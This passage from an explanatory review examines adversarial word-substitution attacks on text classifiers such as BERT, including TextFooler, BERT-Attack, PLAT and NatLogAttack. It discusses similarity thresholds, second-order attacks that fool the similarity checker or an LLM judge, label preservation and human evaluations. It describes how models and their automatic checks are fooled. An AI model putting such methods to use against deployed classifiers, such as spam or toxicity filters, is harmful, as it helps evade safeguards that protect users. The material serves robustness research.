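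| Edits | Largest total angle | Lowest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 radians (29°) | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.0 radians (57°) | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.5 radians (86°) | 0.07 |

TextFooler changes about three words in an average MR sentence. In the worst case, where every edit moves the vector in the same direction, the check alone would allow a final sentence whose vector is almost at right angles to the original's. After seven such edits the check would set no limit, because 7 × 0.5 radians is more than π, the largest possible angle. If the edits instead moved the vector in unrelated directions, at right angles to each other, the cosine after three would be about 0.878³ = 0.68.

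Morris and colleagues published a TextFooler attack that made seven edits to an MR sentence. The original review praised a director for drawing the best from a "large cast in beautifully articulated portrayals that are subtle". After the edits, it described a "wholesale cast in terribly jointed portrayals that are inconspicuous". When several candidates fool the model, TextFooler selects the one closest to the original, but it sets no minimum for similarity to the original.

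The reported average similarity on SNLI is 0.45, which is lower than these limits would suggest. With about one and a half edits per hypothesis, a check that applied every time should have kept most cosines above 0.54, and many above 0.878. Either the check skipped many of the hypotheses, or the reported scores aren't plain cosines.

Comparing every candidate with the original text would prevent the drift, and Morris does this in his own attacks. He compares whole texts because USE and BERTScore were both built for full inputs. In a long text, though, a single swap hardly changes the vector of the whole text. TextFooler avoids this problem by comparing 15-word windows.

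The threshold is also chosen partly for convenience. Li, Ma and colleagues set BERT-Attack's threshold to balance preserving the meaning against the success rate, as they explain in a passage quoted in the source code of TextAttack's *bert attack li 2020*. A threshold chosen this way doesn't mark the point where people stop seeing two texts as equivalent. Finding that point requires human ratings.

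### Attacks on the similarity models

A similarity model is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. Morris calls an edit a first-order adversarial example if it fools the target model and the similarity model correctly scores the meaning as unchanged. If the edit changes the meaning but the similarity model scores it as unchanged, it is a second-order adversarial example, regardless of the target model's output.

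To measure how easily this happens, Morris built two attacks:

- The synonym attack tries to fool a classifier by replacing words with WordNet synonyms. It uses greedy search with word importance ranking, as TextFooler does.
- The antonym attack tries to fool the similarity model. It replaces at least three words with WordNet antonyms and uses beam search to find a version that still scores above the threshold.

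Both attacks use the language model GPT-2 to reject replacements that are much less likely in context than the original word. For entailment, both edit only the hypothesis.

Morris ran the attacks at 26 thresholds, from 0.75 to 1 for most datasets, and plotted the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack. A good similarity measure accepts many synonym edits before it accepts antonym edits. He summarises the curve as ACCS (Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic), which is the area under the curve divided by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates. In his example, an area of 0.105 and highest success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. A measure that accepted all the antonym edits at a single threshold would score 0.

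ACCS suits this comparison because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Replacing cosines with angles would change the thresholds but not the order in which edits pass them.

The table lists the ACCS of USE first, then that of BERTScore. SST-2 is another dataset of film-review sentiment, and ALBERT is a smaller variant of BERT. Each attack used 100 examples.

| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
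|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.730 / 0.590 | 0.678 / 0.569 | 0.721 / 0.575 |
| SST-2 | 0.423 / 0.290 | 0.464 / 0.407 | 0.511 / 0.405 |
| MR | 0.383 / 0.382 | 0.427 / 0.388 | 0.466 / 0.448 |

USE did better than BERTScore in all nine cases, though the two were practically tied for BERT on MR. USE averaged 0.53 and BERTScore 0.45, and Morris notes that neither scored especially high. He concludes that USE is effective and BERTScore "nearly ineffectual", but the averages don't support such a sharp contrast.

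At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris suggests from this that most published adversarial examples may be first-order. But the antonym attack is harder to carry out because it needs three words with suitable antonyms, which a short hypothesis may not have, whereas a real attack can change the meaning with a single poor synonym. The synonym attack's successes also count as first-order only if we assume that WordNet synonyms preserve meaning. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of what share of TextFooler's or BERT-Attack's successes are genuine.

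### Why BERTScore wins a different test

Morris also tested, without running an attack, how well each measure separates texts with the same meaning from texts with different meanings. He scored 1,000 sentence pairs from each of QQP and PAWS. For a third test, he took 1,000 SNLI hypotheses and made ten versions of each, replacing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the words with either synonyms or antonyms.

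The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Edited SNLI hypotheses | 0.635 | 0.710 |

USE did better on ordinary questions, while BERTScore did better on the two sets in which the texts share most of their words. This result fits Zhang, Kishore and colleagues' claim that BERTScore is more robust than other measures on PAWS, but it seems to contradict the ACCS results, since attacks also produce pairs that share most of their words.

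Morris hypothesizes that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words and USE is better at detecting larger ones. The antonym attack always changed at least three words. In an eight-word SNLI hypothesis, replacing 10% to 30% of the words means changing only one or two, so most of the edited SNLI versions had small changes. The published AUC combines all five replacement levels, so it can't confirm this explanation.

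The design of the tests may also explain part of USE's advantage on ACCS. The antonym attack has to change three words, but the synonym attack stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, often after fewer changes. A measure that mostly counted changed words could therefore get a good ACCS, and USE's scores closely follow the number of changed words in Jin and colleagues' results. Counting would not help on the edited SNLI hypotheses, where the synonym and antonym versions had the same share of words replaced.

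Another difference is that AUC measures how well a score ranks typical pairs, while the antonym attack searches for pairs the score gets wrong. BERTScore could be better on average and still have more of these pairs for the attack to find.

The edited SNLI test seems more relevant to attacks that change one or two words of a hypothesis. On that test, BERTScore still ranked a version with antonyms above one with synonyms about 29% of the time, and USE did so about 36%.

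### Language models as judges

Some recent work replaces both measures with a large language model. Sultana and colleagues prompt the model to rate the similarity of two texts from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the success and failure sentences a 1, although USE and BERTScore had scored them as similar.

Sultana and colleagues also describe a case where they think the older scores are too low. An attack rewrote a spam message about "an important customer service announcement" as a notice about changes to a monthly bill, keeping only the phone number. The USE cosine was 0.29 and the BERTScore F1 was 0.83. They argue that the new message still serves the spammer's purpose. It does, but it makes a different claim, so the low USE score seems right for an attack that has to preserve meaning.

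The measures can disagree widely. When Llama-3-70B rewrote hateful or offensive tweets to get them past a classifier, its own similarity ratings averaged 7.7 out of 10, while the USE cosine averaged 0.10. Sultana and colleagues found by manual inspection that Llama had rated some spam rewrites highly even though they kept only fragments of the original. Some fake-news rewrites contained an invented scenario and still got high ratings. Some rewrites of toxic comments were also less offensive than the originals, so the correct label may have changed.

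It is also awkward to set a threshold on a language model's ratings. Sultana and colleagues set the threshold at 7 for GPT-4o but at 6 for Llama, because Llama never gave a 3, 4 or 5. On two of four datasets, the attack using GPT-4o succeeded slightly more often with a threshold of 7 than with 5, which they attribute to variation in the model's output between queries. With a fixed score such as USE's, a stricter threshold could never raise the success rate of the same edits.

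In most of Sultana and colleagues' experiments, the same language model wrote the edits, rated their similarity and served as the target. The attack tries again when a rating is too low, so it can select edits that the judge overrates, which are second-order adversarial examples in Morris's sense. A better judge would make these rarer, but their evidence is individual examples and manual inspection, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o would agree with people.

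Cost is another obstacle for attacks that edit one word at a time. Sultana and colleagues' stronger attack cost about $0.07 per text with GPT-4o, including the calls that wrote the edits, and it checked at most about eight versions. TextFooler may need to score dozens of candidates for one SNLI hypothesis and more than a thousand for an IMDB review. This is probably one reason researchers still use USE, as Singh, Brownlee and Elawady did when they reported scores for GAversary in June 2026.

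## When does a small edit change the correct label?

A similarity score measures how well an edit keeps a text's meaning, but an adversarial example has to keep the correct label, and an edit can keep either one without the other. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) shows a TextFooler attack on a news item about lumps of rock inside Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon. The edited headline names Deimos, a moon of Mars, and the text calls Jupiter a moon. These edits change the meaning, but the item still belongs under science and technology, so BERT's new label, world news, is wrong.

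Small edits are more likely to change the correct label in entailment. Replacing a hypothesis with one that means exactly the same thing can't change its relation to the premise, but attacks often use words that are only close in meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that only a tiny fraction of the replacements proposed by counter-fitted vectors or by BERT are true synonyms. The rest are broader, narrower or merely related words, and substituting one of these can change whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

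### The direction of entailment

Jin and colleagues give an example in their list of TextFooler's errors. The premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running", which the premise entails. They consider only the replacement "girl", but two others help to show the pattern:

| Replacement for "kid" | Relation to "kid" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| person | More general | Entailment |
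| girl | More specific | Neutral |
| adult | Incompatible | Contradiction |

If the premise is "A kid is running," the hypothesis "A person is running" must be true, because every kid is a person. "A girl is running" might be false, because the kid might be a boy. "An adult is running" is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same runner, since an adult could be running somewhere else. Zheng and Zhu (2023) note in *NatLogAttack* that the guidelines for SNLI and MNLI told annotators to treat such possibly unrelated events as contradictions.

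BERT would be right to answer "neutral" after "kid" is changed to "girl", but the two words are similar enough that an attack could well accept the edit and count it as a success.

Logicians call the underlying rule monotonicity. In an ordinary (upward) context, a sentence entails the same sentence with a more general word. In an example from *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (2020), "some cats are playing" entails "some animals are playing". In a downward context, a sentence entails the same sentence with a more specific word, so "all animals are playing" entails "all cats are playing". Negation creates a downward context, so "no kid is running" entails "no girl is running" but not "no person is running".

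Some words reverse the direction of entailment in only part of a sentence. As *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) explains, "every" is downward in its first argument and upward in its second. The first can therefore be replaced with a more specific term and the second with a more general one, so "every kid is running" entails both "every girl is running" and "every kid is moving".

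The direction also reverses if the attack edits the premise. "A girl with red hat is running" still entails "a kid is running", but "a person with red hat is running" doesn't.

Which edits are safe also depends on the original label. For a hypothesis with the edited word in an upward position, the possibilities are:

| Original label | After a more general word | After a more specific word |
|---|---|---|
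| Entailment | Still entailment | Can become neutral or contradiction |
| Neutral | Can become entailment | Can become contradiction |
| Contradiction | Can become neutral or entailment | Still contradiction |

Changing "an adult is running" to "a person is running" turns a contradiction into an entailment. Neutral pairs are the hardest to edit without changing the label, because only an equivalent word is certain to preserve it.

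Cosine similarity can't capture the direction of an edit, because cos(a, b) = cos(b, a). Changing "a kid is running" to "a person is running" in a hypothesis gets the same score as the reverse change, so any threshold accepts both or rejects both, even though only the reverse change can break an entailment. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes direction in its definition of compatible words, so "person" can replace "man" but not the other way round.

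This leaves some doubt about even the newest success rates. RL-ATTACK, which edits only the hypothesis, succeeded about as often on MNLI as on SNLI, but the USE scores that Chen, Zhang and colleagues report can't show how many of its edits were like changing "kid" to "girl".

### Sentiment and paraphrase

In sentiment classification, all three replacements for "kid" are harmless. "The kid gives a wonderful performance" is just as positive if the performer is a person, a girl or an adult. Replacing words that express praise or blame is risky. In one restaurant review that Lei and colleagues print, CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared" in a sentence about the quality of the food. That sentence is now praise, but in the next one the reviewer still calls the clam chowder watery and gross, so the review as a whole arguably remains negative.

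Editing only one sentence of a paraphrase pair can change the correct label if the new word is more specific or more general than the old one. For example, "a kid in a red hat is running" and "a kid wearing a red hat is running" are paraphrases, but changing "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence adds a detail, and changing it to "person" removes one. Strict paraphrases entail each other, so a one-sided edit preserves the label only if the new word is equivalent to the old one.

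Real datasets are looser than this. MRPC's judges accepted pairs in which one sentence had an extra detail, so they might accept "girl" too. Non-paraphrases are much safer to edit, because swapping a word in one sentence rarely makes two different sentences mean the same thing. Shi and Huang's shared-word edits reduce the risk for paraphrases by making the same change in both sentences.

### Fickle and obstinate examples

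A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer after an edit that changes the correct label. BERT's errors on PAWS were mostly of this kind. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the two failures fickle and obstinate. With F for the model's answer, O for the correct label and x′ for the edited text, they are:

- Fickle: F(x′) ≠ F(x), although O(x′) = O(x)
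- Obstinate: F(x′) = F(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x)

Both start from an input that the model classified correctly. The attacks in the earlier sections all look for fickle examples.

One MNLI premise says employers are still driving, and the hypothesis says they "have continued to operate motor vehicles". BERT classified the pair as entailment with 99.3% confidence. Changing "employers" to "employer" in the premise and "continued" to "incessant" in the hypothesis produced a fickle example, and BERT's prediction changed to neutral. In an obstinate example, the hypothesis had "employee" in place of "employers". The premise doesn't mention employees, but BERT still predicted entailment, with 99.5% confidence.

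In the QQP example, both original questions are about the difference between analog and digital systems. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in one question made BERT label the pair as not duplicates. Changing "difference" to "sameness" instead left BERT's label as duplicates and raised its confidence from 92.2% to 97.6%.

Chen and colleagues searched for fickle examples much as TextFooler does, but chose replacements using GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. Each replacement's vector had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's. The search could change any number of words in either sentence. For obstinate examples, they replaced one word in the pair with an antonym from WordNet. They left out neutral MNLI pairs and QQP non-duplicates because an antonym is unlikely to change those labels.

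For the remaining pairs, they assumed that the label changed, though they acknowledge that this isn't always true. If the premise is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether it entails "we should have some outdoor activities". An attack that searches for antonym swaps that don't change BERT's answer will tend to find ones like this, where the correct label also stays the same, so its success rates are probably too high.

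Chen and colleagues then tested whether training against fickle examples makes a model more obstinate. They used two existing methods. SAFER randomly replaces words in the training sentences with near-synonyms, so that the model learns to give all the versions the same label. The other method trains on examples generated by A2T, the gradient-based attack. The table gives the attack success rates against BERT:

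| Training | MNLI: synonyms | MNLI: antonyms | QQP: synonyms | QQP: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced (triplet) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made BERT much less fickle but raised the antonym attack's success rate by 5 to 6 percentage points. For RoBERTa on MNLI, the rate rose 11 points, from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, so neither a standard test nor a synonym attack would have revealed the problem.

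Chen and colleagues explain the trade-off in terms of distance. A synonym edit that changes several words can move a text further than an antonym edit that changes one. If training makes the model give the same answer for every text within the larger distance, the antonym edit won't change its answer either. The word vectors used in SAFER training may have contributed too. Unlike TextFooler's, they aren't adjusted to keep antonyms apart, so some of the "synonyms" may have been antonyms.

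The trade-off can be avoided. A2T training made BERT less fickle without making it more obstinate, and on QQP it reduced both problems. Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that add or remove negation instead of using antonyms. SAFER made BERT more vulnerable to these attacks on QQP, but they found no significant effect on MNLI.

Their own method, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of edit. The triplet version adds this penalty to the normal training loss:

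max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, x_syn is the text with synonyms, x_ant is the text with an antonym, and m is a margin. With m = 1, distances of 0.1 to the synonym version and 0.3 to the antonym version give a penalty of 0.8. Training reduces the penalty by pulling the synonym version closer and pushing the antonym version away. This training cut the antonym attack's success rate on MNLI from 57.5% to 34.3%, but it left BERT more vulnerable to synonyms than SAFER training did.

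Chen and colleagues took the antonyms for both training and testing from WordNet, so the gain may not extend to other edits that change the label. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It edits the numbers in claims that a fact-checking model compares with evidence. A model fine-tuned only on the original claims was almost perfect when the edit kept the number's value, but only 5% to 13% accurate when the edit made a true claim false. Training on one type of label-changing edit raised accuracy on that type to at least 96%, but each model trained this way still failed badly on at least one other type.

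Larger language models can do far better without such training. In *NumPert* (2025), most of them identified over 80% of claims made false by a changed number, and the best, Llama 3.3-70B, identified about 87%.

BERT also seems to miss some of the words that reverse the direction of entailment. "Few people are running" entails "few kids are running", but the inference fails if "few" becomes "a few". *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) reports that BERT gave the same answers when "a few" replaced "few" in a set of test problems. MNLI's training set contains only 77 downward inferences, so BERT had little opportunity to learn the difference.

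### Attacks that try to preserve the label

Zheng and Zhu's NatLogAttack builds the rules of monotonicity into its search. It edits only the hypothesis:

1. It chooses a direction from the correct label. For entailment, the new hypothesis must follow from the old one. For contradiction or neutral, the old one must follow from the new one.
2. A parser works out whether each word is in an upward or a downward position.
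3. The attack takes suitable synonyms and more general or more specific words from WordNet. It can also add or delete adjectives, adverbs and prepositional phrases, which make a claim more or less specific.
4. It keeps up to 100 of the most fluent candidates, as scored by DistilBERT, and submits them until one fools the target model.
5. If none does, it starts another round from the candidate that gave the correct label the lowest probability, up to a total of 500 attempts.

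In one example, the premise is "The purple alien did not throw balls" and the hypothesis is that it did not throw tennis balls. NatLogAttack adds "on her cellphone" to the hypothesis. The new hypothesis is nonsensical, but the label is still entailment because an alien that threw no balls also threw no tennis balls on her cellphone.

The rule for neutral pairs can allow an edit that changes the correct label. "A boy is running" is neutral towards "a sibling is running". The rule allows "sister" to replace "sibling" because every sister is a sibling, but by SNLI's convention "a sister is running" contradicts the premise. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by testing entailment models only with hypotheses that it treats as logically equivalent to the original.

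Zheng and Zhu counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model and most of the crowdworkers chose the intended label. By this measure, NatLogAttack succeeded against BERT 35.7% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34.5% for TextFooler. The gap was larger on MED, a dataset with separate upward and downward examples, where NatLogAttack succeeded 56.9% of the time and TextFooler 47.3%. Because the measure combines fooling the model with keeping the label, it doesn't show how much the rules improved label preservation alone.

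NatLogAttack can also search for obstinate examples, in which an edit changes the correct label but the model's prediction stays the same. In one example, the premise mentions only a big hat. After the attack changed the hypothesis from "She's wearing a nice hat" to "She's wearing a nice straw hat", RoBERTa still predicted entailment. Against BERT on SNLI, edits meant to turn entailment into contradiction succeeded 37.9% of the time and took one query on average, compared with 43 for the label-preserving attack.

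An obstinate example needs the model's answer to stay the same, which the first edit often achieves, whereas a fickle example needs the answer to change, which usually takes a search. Obstinate examples therefore tend to need fewer queries even if models are no more vulnerable to them. Zheng and Zhu take the low number of queries as a sign of greater vulnerability, but the success rates for the two kinds are similar.

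Lei and colleagues' PLAT replaces whole phrases and filters them by label instead of by similarity. It masks a phrase, has the language model BART propose up to 5,000 replacements, and scores each one with a masked language model fine-tuned to predict words for a given label. For a new phrase b in a text with correct label y, the filter computes:

R(b) = L(b, y) / the highest L(b, y′) for any other label y′

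L is the product of the model's probabilities for the words in the phrase. PLAT rejects a phrase if R is below 1. Suppose "soared" has a probability of 0.0002 in a negative review and 0.001 in a positive one. For a negative review, R is 0.0002 / 0.001 = 0.2, so PLAT rejects the word. In the clam chowder review, PLAT changed "really plummeted" to "also somewhat plummeted". The new phrase is still a complaint, but BERT's prediction changed to positive.

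PLAT succeeded on 98.4% of Yelp reviews despite the filter, largely because it had so many candidates to choose from. With only 10 candidates per phrase, its success rate was 38.8%.

Volunteers judged 100 successful attacks on Yelp and found that PLAT preserved the sentiment in 77.1% of cases, compared with 49.8% for CLARE and 53.5% for MAYA, another attack that can replace phrases. PLAT preserved the meaning in only 39.8% of cases and CLARE in 33.3%, so both kept the label more often than the meaning. The sentiment question was strict because it asked whether any change had reversed the sentiment of the part it modified. Changing "plummeted" to "soared" would fail, even if the whole review were still negative.

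The filter may account for only part of PLAT's advantage. Lei and colleagues tested it indirectly by training new classifiers on the edited reviews, since wrong labels should lower accuracy. Classifiers trained only on edited reviews reached 88.8% accuracy with the filter and 87.3% without it. The filter is also trained on the same kind of labelled data as the target model, so it may share some of the target's errors.

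Lei and colleagues also attacked MNLI, but collected human judgments only for Yelp. In one of their MNLI examples, a speaker says a car runs fine but will need something done "sooner or later", and the hypothesis is that it might need some work. CLARE changed "something" to "nothing", which removes the entailment, so BERT's new prediction of neutral was correct. PLAT rewrote an earlier phrase about keeping oil in the car. The premise still entailed the hypothesis, so BERT's change to neutral was an error.

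A more direct approach is to have people check which types of edit preserve the label. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite claims with 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language. Annotators judged 30 rewritten claims per technique, and the study dropped the eight techniques that preserved the label in at most 80% of cases. The other 15 preserved it in 406 of 450 claims (90.2%). This rate may be slightly high because the study used the same claims to choose which techniques to keep.

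## Do people accept the edited sentences, and how many attacks survive stricter limits?

Most papers that introduce an attack include a small study in which people read some of its output, and the results usually look good. Later researchers asked stricter questions and got much worse results. Some asked whether an edited text still means the same as the original, and others asked whether it should still have the same label. An attack can do badly on the first question but well on the second.

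### The developers' own studies

In the TextFooler paper, two native English speakers evaluated 100 adversarial examples from SNLI, made against BERT, and 100 from MR, made against an LSTM. They read a shuffled mix of original and edited texts, rated the grammar of each from 1 to 5, and gave each a label. They also judged whether each edited text was similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to its original.

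| Measure | SNLI | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of originals | 4.50 | 4.22 |
| Grammar of edited texts | 4.27 | 4.01 |
| Same label for original and edited text | 85% | 92% |
| Similarity to the original | 0.86 | 0.91 |

At face value, 85% of TextFooler's successes on SNLI are genuine. Its success rate there was 95.5%, so counting only genuine successes, it fooled BERT on about 81% of the pairs that BERT originally got right. The 15% of successes that weren't genuine may not all be due to the attack, since SNLI's own annotators matched the majority label only 89% of the time. The 85% estimate also comes from a sample of 100, so it has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

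In the BERT-Attack evaluation, three people labeled 100 original and 100 edited texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, their majority vote matched the correct label for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the edited ones. On MNLI, the figures were 90% and 70%. The paper attributes the drop on MNLI to the many words a premise and its hypothesis share, because changing these words makes the label hard for people to predict. That may well be true, but it also suggests that some edits removed the connection between premise and hypothesis that the label depended on.

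The reported average score for meaning was 3.7 for the edited MNLI texts and 3.9 for the originals. A text compared with itself should get full marks, so the annotators were probably rating something other than closeness to the original.

These studies all had few participants. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, counted two for TextFooler, three each for BERT-Attack and BAE, five for CLARE and six for PWWS.

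### Do the changes preserve the meaning?

Morris and colleagues highlighted the differences between the two texts and asked crowdworkers whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They thought the usual question was too easy. It comes from a ready-made form on Mechanical Turk, the website where many researchers hire crowdworkers, and asks how similar two sentences are. People tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. For each attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples.

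TextFooler's edits received an average rating of 3.28, and those of an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. Both were below the threshold of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set.

TextFooler averaged 3.37 on MR alone, which converts to (3.37 − 1) / 4 = 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is far below the 0.91 from the developers' study. The two studies also used different raters and target models, but the different wording of the question probably explains much of the gap.

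Some edits were clearly bad. In one positive review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its answer to negative, which is arguably the right label for the edited sentence.

The workers often disagreed, though. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer on each example. Quite a few workers may therefore have accepted an edit that received a middling score.

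In a separate test on MR, workers judged whether each text was real or computer-altered. They recognised 81% of the originals as real and 57% of TextFooler's edits as altered. Their overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Rating one substitution at a time

A worker who compares two long texts may overlook a bad replacement, so Hauser and colleagues showed people single substitutions from attacks on AG News and Yelp. For each of four attacks, ten workers rated 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated 100 substitutions inside a short text fragment. They rated how far they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

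| Attack | Words alone: average | In context: average | In context: rated above 5 | In context: rated above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

The most surprising result is that BAE's edits got the lowest ratings of all, even though its similarity threshold is much stricter than BERT-Attack's (0.936 against 0.2). The strict threshold made BAE fail more often, and it fooled BERT on AG News 14% of the time, against 79% for BERT-Attack. BAE masks the original word, so its replacements may be unrelated to it.

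PWWS lost the most when workers saw the context, probably because it often chose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in successful attacks on AG News. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the sense the sentence used, while 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, "recommend" can mean to praise something or to push for it, so in "I highly recommend it", "commend" would be an acceptable replacement but "urge" would not.

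The other sources of candidates are worse by this standard. Of 30 candidates for a word, an average of 0.22 from counter-fitted vectors were synonyms in the right sense, compared with 0.14 from BERT with the original word visible and 0.08 with it masked. Chiang and Lee used WordNet to identify synonyms and collected no human ratings. This is a strict test, because a word can be an acceptable substitute in one sentence without being listed as a synonym. Even so, their 20% for PWWS isn't far from the 13% that Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted in context.

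### From single edits to whole attacks

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all the edits in a successful attack would be acceptable. They call an attack valid only if every edit in it passes. If q is the share of single edits that people accept, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

P(valid) ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

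For TextFooler, q is 24%:

| Words changed | Chance that every edit is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.24² = 5.8% |
| 3 | 0.24³ = 1.4% |
| 9 | 0.24⁹ = 0.0003% |

TextFooler changes about nine words on average in AG News texts. Hauser and colleagues weight these chances by how many words each attack actually changed, and estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid. The figure is slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They therefore claim that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

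Almost all of TextFooler's 4% must come from attacks that changed one or two words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training sets, these attacks made up 11% of its successes on AG News and 26% on Yelp. So the 4% estimate depends at least as much on the number of edits as on their quality.

This estimate also depends on only 100 rated fragments, so the true value of q could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 33%. The chance that two edits both pass would therefore be between 3% and 11%.

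A bigger problem is that the formula treats the edits in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is, if anything, too generous. Three of the four attacks choose the last edit partly for its similarity, so it tends to be milder than the others. People are also probably less willing to accept a text with several changes, even if they would accept each one alone.

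The estimate may also be too low, because some texts have many words with good synonyms and others have few. Suppose people would accept 40% of the edits in half of the texts and 8% in the other half. The average is still 24%, but the chance that three edits all pass is now (0.40³ + 0.08³) / 2 = 3.2%, more than twice the 1.4% in the table. At the extreme, if a text's edits were either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of attacks would be valid no matter how many words they changed. The ratings don't measure how strong this effect is, so 4% is better read as a rough figure than as an upper limit.

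In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence and still mean different things. The note was a sensible correction, but it may also have made the workers stricter about near-synonyms.

### Does the label survive?

Hauser and colleagues asked only about meaning. For a news item, that is a much harder test than whether the topic is still sports.

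Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people in the largest study of how people label edited text. They ran nine attacks from the TextAttack library against DistilBERT on film and restaurant reviews of up to 50 words. Participants labelled both original and edited reviews as positive or negative. They were correct on 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the edited reviews.

The raw percentages slightly understate how often an edit kept the label, because people also misjudged 11% of the originals. If they make the same share of mistakes on edited reviews, and s is the share of edits that keep the label, then

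share labelled correctly = 0.888 × s + 0.112 × (1 − s)

The third column below gives the solution for s. The last column gives the average rating of whether the edit preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Attack | Labelled correctly | Estimated share that kept the label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 82% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 77% | 2.07 |
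| BAE | 55.4% | 57% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 57% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 78% | 2.11 |

Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning by their standard. In short reviews, however, about 96% of its successful attacks keep the label. The two results are compatible because participants could usually still tell whether the reviewer liked the film, even though they gave TextFooler's edits only a middling score for meaning.

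BAE and CLARE did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Both fill gaps with words proposed by a masked language model, which can easily have the opposite sentiment to the original. Some of these edits may have made the review unclear instead of reversing its sentiment, and the calculation can't distinguish between the two.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of changed words had no effect on whether people chose the correct label, although more changes made the text less clear and more suspicious. The steep fall with each extra edit in Hauser and colleagues' formula therefore doesn't seem to apply to sentiment labels. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced their sample across shares of changed words, up to 40%, so it isn't typical of what each attack produces.

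Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the edited reviews, compared with 21% of the originals. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's purpose. A scam email has to convince a reader as well as get past a filter. An odd phrase matters less in a test of whether BERT understands reviews, as long as the label is clear.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked crowdworkers about paraphrase, naturalness and sentiment separately. They compared TextFooler with two white-box attacks on short Yelp reviews, using an LSTM as the target. TextFooler did best overall. They conclude that all the methods succeed partly by reversing the sentiment. But TextFooler and one white-box attack kept the sentiment more often in the setting where they fooled the classifier more, so the pattern isn't entirely consistent.

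### TFAdjusted

If many edits are poor, the obvious remedy is to tighten the limits and run the attack again. Morris and colleagues did this with TextFooler and called the result TFAdjusted. They chose its limits as follows:

1. Workers rated pairs of words, and Morris and colleagues used the ratings to set the lowest allowed cosine between counter-fitted vectors at 0.90. TextFooler's limit is 0.5.
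2. With that limit in place, they generated examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Workers on average agreed that the meaning survived at 0.98, so this became the sentence threshold.
3. They added LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, and rejected any edit that introduced an error it could detect.

The 0.98 comes from a version of BERT fine-tuned to measure similarity, not from USE, so it isn't directly comparable to TextFooler's 0.878.

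| Dataset | Meaning (1–5): TextFooler | Meaning (1–5): TFAdjusted | Success rate: TextFooler | Success rate: TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
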